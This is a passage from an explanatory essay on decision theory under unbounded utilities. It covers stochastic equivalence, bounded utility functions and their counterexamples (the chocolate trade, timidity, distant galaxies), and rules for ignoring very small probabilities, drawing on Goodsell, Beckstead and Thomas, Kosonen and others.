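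We still have to show that Highland Park is worth 0. Each loss in it is twice the gain just before it and half as likely. Let Q be the gamble that keeps only the gains, with their probabilities scaled up to total 1. Highland Park is then a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of −2 times Q.

By relative expectation, Q is exactly as good as a 1/4 chance of 4 times Q and otherwise 0, since the average difference between them is zero. It follows that Q is also as good as a 1/2 chance of 2 times Q and otherwise 0. If Q were better than that, then by the scale principle, 2 times Q would be better than a 1/2 chance of 4 times Q. Together, these would make Q better than a 1/4 chance of 4 times Q, which we have just ruled out. The same reasoning shows that Q isn't worse.

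We can therefore replace Q in Highland Park with an even chance of 2Q or 0. This gives a 1/3 chance each of 2Q, −2Q and 0. The gains and losses now match, so by reflection Highland Park is worth 0, and the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

Hájek had already counted six approaches that give the Pasadena game this value, including Easwaran's. The symmetry argument also covers the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation. Adding 1/2 to each of its results gives 2.5, −2.5, 4.5, −4.5 and so on. Each gain is now the same size as the loss after it but more likely. Cancelling each loss against an equal chance of the matching gain leaves a 1/3 chance of 2.5, a 1/30 chance of 4.5 and so on. This has an expected utility of ln 2 + 1/2, so the original game is worth ln 2.

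These values depend on the symmetry principles, which Ruth could doubt for the same reason she gave up the countable sure-thing principle. Like that principle, they hold for all simple gambles but could still fail for others. But Goodsell proves that the symmetry principles are consistent with DTU and L¹ Continuity, so Ruth at least knows that they won't lead to another contradiction.

### Can gambles with the same probabilities differ in value?

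Everything in DTU depends on stochastic dominance, which implies stochastic equivalence. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argue that stochastic equivalence fails once utility is unbounded.

In their example, someone tosses a coin once and then keeps tossing until it lands heads, which takes n further tosses. Gamble Z pays 2ⁿ whatever the first toss was. Gamble X pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the first toss was heads and 2 if it was tails. Gamble Y pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was tails.

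| n | Z | X (heads / tails) | Y (heads / tails) | X + Y | 2Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 / 2 | 2 / 16 | 18 | 16 |

All three gambles give the St Petersburg prizes with the usual probabilities, so stochastic equivalence implies that they are equally good. Yet X and Y together always yield exactly 2 more than twice what Z yields.

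Seidenfeld and colleagues work with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which a person's value for a gamble is the price at which she would either buy or sell it. Her prices are coherent if no finite set of trades at those prices makes her certain to lose. No finite price is high enough for Z, but the difference between X and Z can still have a price. If X and Y are both exactly as good as Z, then exchanging Z for X should be worth nothing, exchanging Z for Y should be worth nothing, and so should making both exchanges. But someone who makes both exchanges is certain to gain 2, so X and Y cannot both be exactly as good as Z.

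The problem can arise even when expected utility is finite. The game that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, but de Finetti's theory allows a person to price it at 2 + b for some positive b. An extra toss again gives two more games with the same probabilities for each payoff: one pays n + 1 on heads and 1 on tails, and the other pays 1 on heads and n + 1 on tails. Together they always pay 2 more than the original game. If the person priced all three at 2 + b, then 2(2 + b) would equal (2 + b) + 2, and b would be zero. Anyone who prices the game above its expected utility must therefore give different prices to gambles with the same probabilities for each payoff.

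In the example with X, Y and Z, Y is the first-toss game and Z is the second-toss game. If Ruth treats X and Y alike, each must be better than Z by 1. This agrees with the countable sure-thing principle, which also favoured the first-toss game. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, who build on Colyvan's and Easwaran's rules, likewise deny that the two games are equally good. Comparing gambles by their differences requires knowing which prizes go with which tosses, which can't be worked out from the probabilities of the prizes alone.

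Goodsell takes this approach seriously because a single principle implies so many others. The principle, which he calls Addition Invariance, is that X is at least as good as Y exactly when the gamble X − Y is at least as good as nothing. With a few weak assumptions, it implies the ordinary sure-thing principle, the shift principle and relative expectation for simple differences. If the ranking is complete, it also implies reflection and a version of the scale principle for fractions. In DTU, by contrast, the sure-thing principle is an axiom and the symmetries need a separate argument.

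His main objection is that subtracting gambles requires facts that a person rarely has. Suppose Ruth can play the St Petersburg game with the usual coin, or with a spare coin used for the first toss only. To subtract one game from the other, she has to know how the coin she didn't use for the first toss would have landed. If it would have landed the same way, the difference is always zero and the games are equally good. If the two results are independent, the difference has no expected utility and the games might not be equally good. Stochastic equivalence makes the question irrelevant, as most people would surely want.

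Goodsell also considers how good it would be to learn what someone chose. Suppose a person picks between X and Z at random, independently of the coins, and X is better. Learning that she picked X would leave the probability of every result unchanged, so it is hard to see how that could be good news. One can reply that the value of a choice is different from the value of learning about it, but the two usually differ only when a choice is a sign of something it doesn't cause, which isn't the case here. Goodsell concludes that we probably shouldn't give up stochastic equivalence.

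Christopher Meacham agrees, and calls stochastic equivalence a "Moorean fact", one more certain than any argument against it. His difference minimising theory also compares gambles by their differences, but it pairs their results to make the differences as small as possible, whichever tosses produce them, so X and Z match perfectly. Meacham keeps only a weaker form of Addition Invariance, on which X is not worse than Y exactly when X − Y is not worse than nothing. This is consistent with stochastic equivalence, but it means accepting that many gambles are incomparable.

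### Guidance from a ranking that no one can specify

Completeness also has a drawback. Ultrafilters of the kind Goodsell uses provably exist, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't produce an example. Nobody can write down a rule that determines, for every set of caps, whether it is large. *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (Lauwers 2016) is about this limitation. The consistency proof for the symmetry principles is also nonconstructive. It starts from an incomplete ranking and shows that it can be completed, without showing how.

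If Ruth's values were supposed to be one of these complete rankings, she could never consult it. The approach of Seidenfeld and colleagues has a similar gap. Under Addition Invariance, at most one of the three pairs among X, Y and Z can be equally good, but Goodsell points out that it could be any of the three.

However, Ruth can draw conclusions from the axioms without the whole ranking. She can show in a few lines, without an ultrafilter, that the alternating game is worth −1/2. She needs the unspecifiable ranking only to know that her axioms don't contradict each other, and a proof that such a ranking exists is enough for that.

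But her conclusion depends on completeness. Without it, the argument shows only that the alternating game is neither better nor worse than −1/2, and the rule about equal caps gives the same result. She might doubt that her reflected values settle every comparison, especially if no amount of reflection could tell her how. Easwaran starts from this more modest position in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, treating dominance as the most basic preference that rationality requires and accepting that some gambles are incomparable.

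Even so, every complete ranking that satisfies DTU and the symmetry principles values the alternating game at −1/2. Ruth can therefore treat −1/2 as its value without deciding how to fill the gaps in her ranking. Where the complete rankings disagree, she has no such reason to favour either gamble. But if her ranking satisfies the other axioms, she can settle an open comparison either way without violating them. Each decision may limit her consistent options in later comparisons, but at least one will always remain.

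## Should reflection settle on bounded utilities?

The contradictions so far all depend on values without a limit, so Ruth could decide that utility has one. She can do this without changing her mind about which outcomes are better. Suppose she gives N extra happy lives the utility

U(N) = 1 − 2^(−N/10¹⁰).

Ten billion lives then have utility 1/2, and each further ten billion halves the distance to 1, which no number of lives ever reaches.

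| Extra happy lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 billion | 0.067 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 20 billion | 0.75 |
| 100 billion | 0.999 |
| 1 trillion | about 1 − 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

More lives are still always better. We can compress any real-valued utility in a similar way. For example, replacing every utility x with x/(1 + |x|) keeps outcomes in the same order and puts their utilities between −1 and 1. So Ruth can still agree with utilitarians about every choice between sure outcomes, and only her attitude to risk changes.

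She would hardly notice the change at ordinary scales. She values an even chance of a million extra lives, and otherwise none, the same as 499,991 lives for certain, instead of 500,000. The change is drastic at larger scales, where she prefers ten billion lives for certain to an even chance of any finite number, because the expected utility of that gamble is always below 1/2.

### What a bound buys

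With this function, every gamble over numbers of happy lives has an expected utility, because each outcome adds at most its probability to the sum, and the probabilities add up to 1.

In a St Petersburg game with lives as prizes, the first thirty or so outcomes each add about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to the expected utility, much as they would if utility were proportional to lives. Once the prizes are well past ten billion lives, each outcome adds about half as much as the one before. The total expected utility is about 2.35 × 10⁻⁹, so the game is better than 33 lives for certain and worse than 34.

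The contradictions disappear too. Expected utility is now the average of the expected utilities given each answer to a question, even if there are infinitely many answers, so Ruth can accept the countable sure-thing principle. The first-toss game used to be better than the second-toss game whatever she learned. Now it is better only if the second-toss game's first heads took 17 tosses or fewer. From 18 tosses on, an even chance of double the prize no longer makes up for an even chance of just two lives. Overall, the games are equally good, as stochastic equivalence requires.

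She also avoids Lin's predicament. If she held an unplayed ticket, she would swap it for one that had already won 64 lives but not for one that had won 32. Christiano's proofs don't apply to her because they require an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and to her nothing is twice as good as ten billion lives.

A limit on utility also has some direct appeal. Goodsell, who argues against one, asks us to assign utility 0 to an asteroid wiping out humanity and utility 1 to humanity flourishing. If utility is unbounded, then for any positive probability, however small, some outcome is so good that we should give up certain flourishing for a gamble that gives us that outcome with that probability and the asteroid otherwise. He admits it is not obvious that any outcome could be that important.

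### Chocolate and ninety-nine trillion lives

McGee devised the infinite series of bets that makes a person with unbounded utilities lose a dollar, but he still thought it unreasonable to limit utilities. In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, he argues that a limit would commit us to the absurd view that we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, if it started far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. Years that far off would add almost nothing to a utility already near its limit, while the Snickers bar would add a small fixed amount.

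As Russell and Isaacs point out, this assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of the person's life is like. Someone could instead combine the pleasure of the bar and the happy years into a single total and then compress it. A thousand happy years would always add more to the total than a Snickers bar would, so she would never make the trade.

Goodsell's version avoids the assumption by putting the chocolate and the extra lives in different outcomes of a fair coin toss. The numbers here come from applying Ruth's function to a trillion lives.

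| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | one person lives happily and gets an extra chocolate bar | a trillion people live happily, and 99 trillion die painlessly as babies |
| No chocolate | one person lives happily | all 100 trillion people live happily |

On tails, giving up the chocolate raises Ruth's utility from 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a gain of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. On heads, one happy life is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. So she must choose the chocolate if it adds more than about 10⁻²⁰ of a happy life, or about thirty trillionths of a second of an eighty-year life. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous. Raising the limit doesn't help, because a larger number of lives produces the same result.

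He also gives an example that doesn't involve chocolate. Suppose Ruth can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving ten. The gamble is about five times as good. Then suppose there are a trillion such groups of ten, and she can either save one person in each group or toss a single coin to save everybody or nobody. Saving one in each group has a utility of almost 1, and the coin toss has a utility of about 1/2. So the gamble, which she would choose for any one group, is the wrong choice for all of them together.

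This second case is less damaging than the first. Everyone's life depends on the same coin, and many careful people would refuse to stake a trillion lives on one toss. If each group had its own coin, about five trillion people would almost certainly live, and Ruth's function would favour the gamble again.

Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years. This rules out a limit on the value of extra life, whatever we assume about how the value of a life adds up. If no amount of extra life could be worth more than a million times as much as the dollar, he should keep the dollar whenever the chance was below one in a million.

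His preferences seem harmless partly because he has only a dollar to lose. But if he ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and fifty good years are worth some finite number of dollars to him, he must also be willing to give up fifty good years for a tiny chance of a long enough life. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has reason to doubt his original preferences.

### Caution near the limit

After the devil's trades, Ruth had to choose among fanaticism, timidity and circular rankings, and with a bounded utility she is timid. Beckstead and Thomas use a lottery to show how strange timidity can be. A machine saves 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves ten times as many people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. She then offers to multiply the usual number by ten again,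 with one fewer person saved if the machine malfunctions, and so on.

Each change seems clearly worth making, and by Ruth's function the first nine are. But she must refuse the tenth, which would raise the usual number saved from one trillion to ten trillion and lower the number saved in a malfunction from 991 to 990. By her function, one life in an outcome of probability 0.001 matters more than nine trillion in an outcome of probability 0.099. Someone whose utility is proportional to the number of lives saved would accept every change, and after a thousand of them nobody would survive a malfunction.

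Beckstead and Thomas give a simpler example about a single life. Suppose a coin toss decides between ten billion years of happy life and an hour of misery, and the utility of the happy life is already very close to the upper limit. Extending the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years would then not be worth adding one second to the misery.

A limit on how bad outcomes can be leads to the opposite attitude, risk-seeking. If Ruth treats lives of suffering in the same way, so that N of them have utility −U(N), then 30 billion such lives have utility −0.875. An even chance of 20 billion or 10⁸⁰ such lives has a slightly higher expected utility. She should therefore risk a vastly larger disaster for an even chance of reducing the number who suffer by a third. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible, and they seem right.

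### Distant galaxies and doubtful histories

They also object that a timid person's choices depend on events she can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy may contain a trillion happy lives, and Ruth can carry out one of two projects here.

| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1 in 2 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 1 trillion lives | none | none |
| Small project | none | 1 trillion lives | none |
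| Large project | 1 trillion trillion lives | none | none |

The large project would create a trillion times as many lives as the small one, with a trillion times the probability. But it would succeed only if the distant galaxy were full, when utility is already near its limit. The small project would succeed only if the galaxy were empty, so Ruth must prefer the small project.

This happens only because the projects' success is linked to what happens in the galaxy. If the two were independent, the large project would be better by Ruth's function, and the galaxy wouldn't affect her choice, because adding lives elsewhere shrinks all the relevant differences in utility by the same factor. But this feature depends on the form of the function she chose, and no function with it is bounded both above and below. If she also limits how bad suffering can be, even independent facts about distant places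 can change her decisions.

Fanatics too must give up Separability in full, so they can't claim that distant events never matter to them. Beckstead and Thomas object to timidity because it makes the dependence on distant events so extreme.

Bounded utilities don't even guarantee that Ruth can ignore long shots. In another of their cases, a utopian society has good records of a happy past, but historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. One policy would help everyone alive if the records are true. Another would help only a few people, and only if the records are false.

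Suppose the happy past contained a trillion lives, and without it the total would be close to zero. The first policy would give each of ten billion people a benefit worth a hundredth of a life, and the second would give the same benefit to each of a thousand people. Under Ruth's function, the second policy is better even if the probability of a conspiracy is only 1 in 10²³.

### Intuitions about huge numbers

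Defenders of these results usually argue that people's intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000, an error that psychologists call scope neglect. People also care more about a loss than about missing an equal gain, so how a choice is described can change their answers. Goodsell's choice mentions babies who die, and it might seem less clear-cut if it were only about how many happy people will come to exist.

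But this evidence doesn't clearly favour a limit. Russell and Isaacs use it against people who reject long shots because giving up a lot for them feels wrong, and that feeling is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit. Scope neglect also can't explain why the chocolate seems a bad choice. Someone who neglected scope would see little difference between one trillion lives and 100 trillion, whereas most people presumably think the difference matters enormously. A defender of bounded utilities needs to explain why people would overestimate that difference, perhaps by saying that we imagine the extra 99 trillion lives as if nobody else existed.

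Christiano has a more practical complaint about unbounded utilities. He tried to use utilities proportional to population to work out how valuable it would be to speed up technological progress and how bad an AI takeover would be, but found no sensible adjustment that gave him coherent answers. In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, his 2022 post with the first of his proofs, he explains that under his actual beliefs the expected number of happy people is not finite, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg game. He expects large but bounded utilities to support ordinary advice about the future, such as keeping options open and finding out more.

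This gives people who hold something like the 1/n belief about future lives a good reason to want a bound on utility. But wanting a usable method doesn't show that a trillionth life matters less when someone's life is at risk.

### Is the utility function up for grabs?

Yudkowsky refuses to revise his values to satisfy the theorems. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he considers McGee's argument that people with unbounded utilities are open to a Dutch book. He replies that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper limit.

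He adds that there is no finite number of years, N, for which he would choose the first of these options over the second:

- an 80.0001% chance of living N years
- an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years

If utility approaches a limit as life gets longer, and eternal life has exactly that utility, there must be such an N. When N is large enough, N years are almost as good as eternal life, so the first option loses almost nothing in the 80% of cases. It gains more than it loses in the remaining 0.0001%, where N years are better than a googolplex. To avoid this, a person with bounded utilities would have to give eternal life a utility some way above that limit.

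One response is that utilities only describe preferences, and people can be wrong about their own preferences. A commenter on Christiano's post observes that people can easily say "I have unbounded utility" without this having any connection to how they decide. Everyday choices don't look like those of someone whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined. Yudkowsky's reflections are not entirely settled either, and in *The Lifespan Dilemma* he admits that his intuitions get stranger the more he examines them. The first reply suggests that he saw how foolish scope neglect is and jumped to the opposite extreme, when the truth might lie in between.

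Unbounded utilities are consistent with DTU, which leaves out the countable sure-thing principle. This weakens the argument others make that reflected values must at least be consistent, so nobody's are unbounded if unbounded values lead to contradictions. Ruth therefore has to decide whether to give up the sure-thing principle or her judgement about lives. In reflective equilibrium, she can revise a principle about infinitely many answers as easily as that judgement.

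She might reasonably think the judgement is the weaker of the two. She concluded that, for every n, a 1/n chance of n lives is as good as one life for certain, but she can't have considered every n and presumably extended the pattern from a few small numbers. If she now stops the pattern at some point, she can still care about each person as much as before and will still prefer more happy lives to fewer.

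But she must also be able to accept what the new values imply. If she considers the chocolate and the golden ticket carefully and still can't believe the answers, she has adopted the limit only to avoid trouble. These aren't her reflected values, because she doesn't endorse them. Christiano describes rejecting unbounded utilities as by far the easiest way out of his paradox, but he doubts that we get to "reject" a preference. One reader of his post reported giving up unbounded utilities because of it.

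### Where the limit would come from

Ruth would have a better reason to accept a limit if it followed from something she already believed about value or risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a very long life would eventually stop being worth having, which might limit how good a life can be. His argument doesn't extend easily to the number of lives, since the trillionth person enjoys her life as much as the first. A similar limit is even less plausible for suffering.

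Beckstead and Thomas also consider the possibility that value has no limit but that reasonable people are very averse to risk. This fits Ruth's function well, because she can believe that every life adds the same value and still use bounded utilities to rank gambles. It doesn't fit Buchak's theory, in which a separate function represents caution, so a limit on utility would more naturally be a limit on how good outcomes are. Ordinary caution also isn't nearly strong enough to bound utility, since even a utility function that is the logarithm of the number of lives has no upper limit.

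The philosopher James Joyce argued that utilities should be bounded because giving the St Petersburg game infinite utility leads to violations of dominance. Russell and Isaacs reply that this is a problem only if ∞ is the only value above all the finite ones. They also show that the countable sure-thing principle doesn't require bounded real-valued utilities, because some rankings with infinite values satisfy it too.

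Even a conclusive argument for bounded utilities might not determine what the bound should be. Savage's axioms, including P7, require utilities to be bounded but allow any finite bound. Suppose Ruth replaced 10¹⁰ in her function with 10⁵⁰, and that a chocolate bar adds a billionth of the value of a happy life.

| | With 10¹⁰ | With 10⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the St Petersburg game | about 34 lives | about 167 lives |
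| Lives needed before she must choose the chocolate | about 6 × 10¹¹ | about 2 × 10⁵² |
| A billion lives for certain, or a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of 10⁵⁰ lives | the billion lives | the long shot |

With the larger number, Ruth avoids absurd caution in any situation she is likely to face, but she must accept long shots that most opponents of fanaticism would reject. With the smaller one, she can refuse those long shots, but she becomes extremely cautious at scales humanity might reach.

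The choice also affects how she should think about the future. If she holds the 1/n belief and uses 10⁵⁰, nearly three quarters of the future's expected utility comes from the possibility of more than 10²⁰ happy lives. Her decisions then depend heavily on a number she had to choose without guidance from any of the consistency arguments.

### Doubts about the limit

After weighing all this, Ruth might be fairly confident, but not certain, that her utilities should be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a slight doubt can make her a fanatic again. They assume that every theory of value she gives some credence ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and that her own preferences do too. They also assume a Pareto principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another according to all these theories, she weakly prefers it, and if it is also better according to at least one of them,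 she strictly prefers it.

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If any of those functions is unbounded above, so is hers, unless another theory cancels it out by counting the same lives as bad.

For example, suppose she gives a weight of 0.999999 to her bounded function and 0.000001 to one proportional to the number of lives, scaled so that both give a single life about the same utility. Above about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ lives, the proportional part exceeds the most that the bounded part can contribute, and the theory she considers almost certainly false largely determines her choices. A smaller weight on that theory would only raise the number of lives at which this happens.

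Beckstead and Thomas treat this as a problem for using expected utility to deal with uncertainty about values, and they mention two alternatives. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend "My Favourite Theory", on which a person should follow the theory she considers most likely. This would let Ruth keep her limit, but a small change in her confidence could reverse her choices. Brian Weatherson and others doubt that there are any interesting rules for how to act when uncertain which values are correct.

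Ruth could also compress the unbounded theory's utilities before adding them to her own. She would still prefer one sure outcome to another whenever all the theories did. But she would no longer always follow them when they agreed about a gamble, because she would accept the unbounded theory's ranking of outcomes without accepting its attitude to risk.

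## Should very small probabilities be ignored?

Ruth could also leave her utilities unbounded and treat every sufficiently small probability as zero. She could then refuse Pascal's mugger however many lives he promised, and she would count only finitely many of the St Petersburg game's prizes.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" even if they add a great deal to the expectation. Later defenders suggested thresholds below which probabilities could be ignored. The French naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet based theirs on risks of death that people ignore, while the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a far lower one.

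| | Threshold | Where it comes from | St Petersburg cases that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | the difference between that chance at 47 and at 37 | 17 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | 50 |

Buffon's threshold falls between the thirteenth case, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192, and the fourteenth, at 1 in 16,384, so only the first thirteen cases count. Each adds 1 to the expected utility, so the game is worth about 13 lives. The Pasadena game gets a value too, because its first thirteen terms add up to about 0.73 in any order. If the threshold were 1 in 20,000, the fourteenth term would also count and the value would fall to 0.66.

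Buffon argues from the fact that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying today, although the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what people ignore doesn't settle what they should ignore. The objection matters for Ruth, since reflection is supposed to correct careless habits. Monton thinks each person may choose a threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds this plausible for someone's own preferences but less so for judging which gambles are morally better.

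Nicholas Smith defends the more modest view that a person may ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Decision theory already leaves out outcomes with probability zero, and he argues that no rule can require infinite precision. The threshold can differ from gamble to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that permission to ignore these outcomes doesn't stop anyone from paying a fortune for the St Petersburg game. And if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be lower than all their probabilities, so Ruth might never ignore anything in such gambles, in which case she would still be a fanatic.

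To avoid fanaticism, she needs a threshold that also applies to simple gambles. Suppose she ignores all chances below 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million lives is worth 100 lives to her, but if that chance falls by a millionth of itself, it is worth nothing. She would therefore give up 99 lives to prevent the probability from falling by one in ten billion. This violates Continuity, because 50 lives for certain is worse than the original gamble but better than every mixture of that gamble with nothing.

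The threshold doesn't fully protect Ruth from fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas observe that a chance exactly at the threshold still counts in full, so with unbounded utilities, some finite prize at that chance is better than a billion lives for certain. Making the threshold vague, or shrinking probabilities gradually as they approach it, wouldn't remove the problem, because a large enough prize can make up for the shrinking as long as the chance keeps some weight.

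### Dropping outcomes

The simplest way to discount is to drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scale up the other probabilities until they total 1. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and a lottery will save between 1,000,001 and 2,000,000 people, with every number equally likely. Each result has a probability of one in a million, so we have to drop them all, and there is nothing left to scale up. If we describe the same lottery in blocks of ten thousand results, each block has a 1% chance, so we drop none of them and the lottery is worth about 1.5 million lives.

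Kosonen suggests counting two results as different outcomes only if one is better than the other. This helps if a million tickets would each save ten people in a different village and Ruth doesn't care which village it is, but not with the lottery above, where every extra life makes the result better. Ruth could lower her threshold for that lottery until some results are probable enough to count. But if a dart lands at random on a board and every point gives a slightly different utility, each outcome may have probability zero, and then no positive threshold is low enough.

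Dropping outcomes also violates statewise dominance, since a below-threshold chance of saving a million lives counts as no better than nothing. Using ordinary expected utility to break ties isn't enough to fix this. In one of Kosonen's examples, given here with lives in place of dollars, the threshold is 3% and someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls.

| Ball | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
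| 1–49 | 10 lives | 10 lives |
| 50 | 10 lives | 100 lives |
| 51 | 100 lives | 100 lives |
| 52–100 | none | none |

Option A has a 1% chance of saving a hundred lives and option B has a 2% chance, so Ruth drops that outcome from both. Option A then saves ten lives with probability 50/99, for an expected value of 5.05 lives, and option B saves ten lives with probability 49/98, for an expected value of 5. She ranks option A higher, although option B is never worse and is better if ball 50 comes up.

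Monton replies that expected utility theory has the same fault, since it ignores improvements in possible cases with probability zero. But ball 50 has a positive probability, and expected utility theory never ignores improvements in such cases. Ruth could instead rule out dominated options before she discounts, though Kosonen finds this ad hoc.

### Dropping states

If Ruth drops improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, she ignores balls 50 and 51 for both options. The options then tie, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of option B.

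But states can also be described more or less finely. Suppose Ruth groups balls into one state when, under each option she is comparing, they all give the same result. The threshold is now 2%, and she has three options.

| Ball | Long shot | Sure thing | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 lives | 10 lives | 1,000 lives |
| 2 | 1,000 lives | 10 lives | 1 life |
| 3–100 | none | 10 lives | 1 life |

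When she compares the long shot with the sure thing, balls 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2% chance, which she counts, so the long shot wins by 20 lives to 10. When she compares the sure thing with the compromise, ball 1 is a state of its own, so she drops it and the sure thing wins by 10 lives to 1. When she compares the compromise with the long shot, balls 1 and 2 are separate states, so she drops both and the compromise wins by one life to none, which makes her preferences cyclic.

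She can avoid the circle by comparing all three at once. Balls 1 and 2 are then separate, so she ignores both, and the sure thing is best. But without the compromise, she would choose the long shot, so adding an option she doesn't want changes which of the others she picks. She could also compare each option separately with doing nothing, but that brings back the mistake about options A and B.

### Cutting off the tails

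Kosonen finds it more plausible to order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, cut the same small probability off each end, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The lottery with a million results then loses only its ten best and ten worst results, so it is still worth about 1.5 million lives however finely Ruth describes it. Options A and B tie at about 5.1, and the tie-break favours option B, as it should. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the St Petersburg game is worth about 13.4 lives.

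A related rule keeps the top results but counts them as less good. Ruth has a 1 in 8,192 chance of winning at least 2¹⁴ lives in the St Petersburg game, but only a 1 in 16,384 chance of winning more. So she counts every larger prize as 2¹⁴, and the game is worth 15 lives. This is similar to the caps that can extend expected utility to infinite gambles, but here the cap depends on the gamble.

Both rules apply to the total value of an outcome, so they don't always protect Ruth from the mugger. Suppose she believes that, for every n, there is a 1/n chance of at least n billion future lives. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she considers totals of up to ten trillion lives whether or not she meets a mugger. If he promises a trillion more, most of the totals he might bring about are outside the tail, so a one-in-a-million chance that he is honest can still determine her choice.

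She could avoid this by discounting only gains and losses compared with what would happen otherwise. She would then refuse the mugger, but Kosonen notes that this version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

### Mixing can reverse a preference

All these versions violate Independence, even for simple gambles. Suppose Ruth's threshold is 1 in 10,000 and she can plan either of two rescues. A ship must first reach an island, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will.

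| | If the ship arrives | Before it sails |
|---|---|---|
| Bold rescue | a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving ten million, worth 10,000 lives | a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving ten million, worth nothing |
| Safe rescue | 1,000 lives for certain | a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000, worth 10 lives |

If the ship arrives, Ruth prefers the bold rescue. If it doesn't, the plans are equally good. But before it sails she prefers the safe rescue, because the ship's small chance of arriving brings the bold rescue's chance of success below her threshold. Lin's troubles came from a question with infinitely many answers, and Ruth could have avoided them by giving up only the countable sure-thing principle. Whether the ship arrives has only two answers, so here she also violates the ordinary sure-thing principle.

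Kosonen uses a money pump described by Gustafsson to show how this can lead to a needless loss. Suppose the safe rescue is already planned, but the captain will offer to switch to the bold one if the ship arrives. Ruth knows that she would accept, so she expects a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving ten million people, which she values at nothing. She would give up one life now to rule out the offer if she could, since the safe rescue is worth ten lives to her. But she could have kept the safe rescue without giving up a life by declining the offer when it came, and she knew from the start what choices she would face.

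A resolute chooser would plan to decline the offer and then keep to the plan. That seems acceptable here, since it only means saving 1,000 people for certain instead of taking a long shot. But another of Kosonen's cases, again with lives in place of dollars, is much harder to accept. The threshold is 2%, and there is a 98% chance that one person will be saved whatever Ruth does. In the remaining 2%, she can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save one person or lose a million.

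In advance, the disaster has a probability of only 1%, so Ruth ignores it. The gamble raises the chance of saving one person from 98% to 99%, so she plans to take it. If she is resolute, she will go through with it even when she knows she faces an even chance of killing a million people. The number of deaths could be as large as we like. We could also make the disaster almost certain once the choice arises by setting its overall chance just under 2%.

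Even if Ruth isn't resolute, she would lock in the gamble in advance if she could. A defender might reply, perhaps rightly, that calling this irrational only restates the objection to her preference. But her reflected values are the ones she endorses after careful thought, and it is hard to believe she would endorse this preference.

She could instead do whatever looks best at each point without thinking about her later choices. She would then not pay to rule out the captain's offer, though she would still accept it if the ship arrived. But Kosonen shows that she would lose money in a reversed version of the pump. She would also end up taking the long shots she wanted to avoid. Suppose the threshold is just under 1%, and she accepts a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10 and a 99% chance of losing a cent. If she wins, she swaps the $10 for a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance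 of losing $10. If she wins again, she swaps the $10,000 for a 1% chance of winning $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. Each gamble looks good when she takes it, but together they give her a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and an almost certain loss.

A better defence questions the money pump's assumption that if Ruth refused to pay, she would still expect to choose rationally when the captain makes his offer. Refusing would itself be a mistake by her own standards. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) constructs a money pump that doesn't need this assumption, but it targets people who care whether probabilities are known or unknown. A discounter can therefore still dispute the assumption, although doing so doesn't make her reversed preference any more reasonable.

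### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that we cannot rationally neglect probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that Smith's view, combined with a consistency principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

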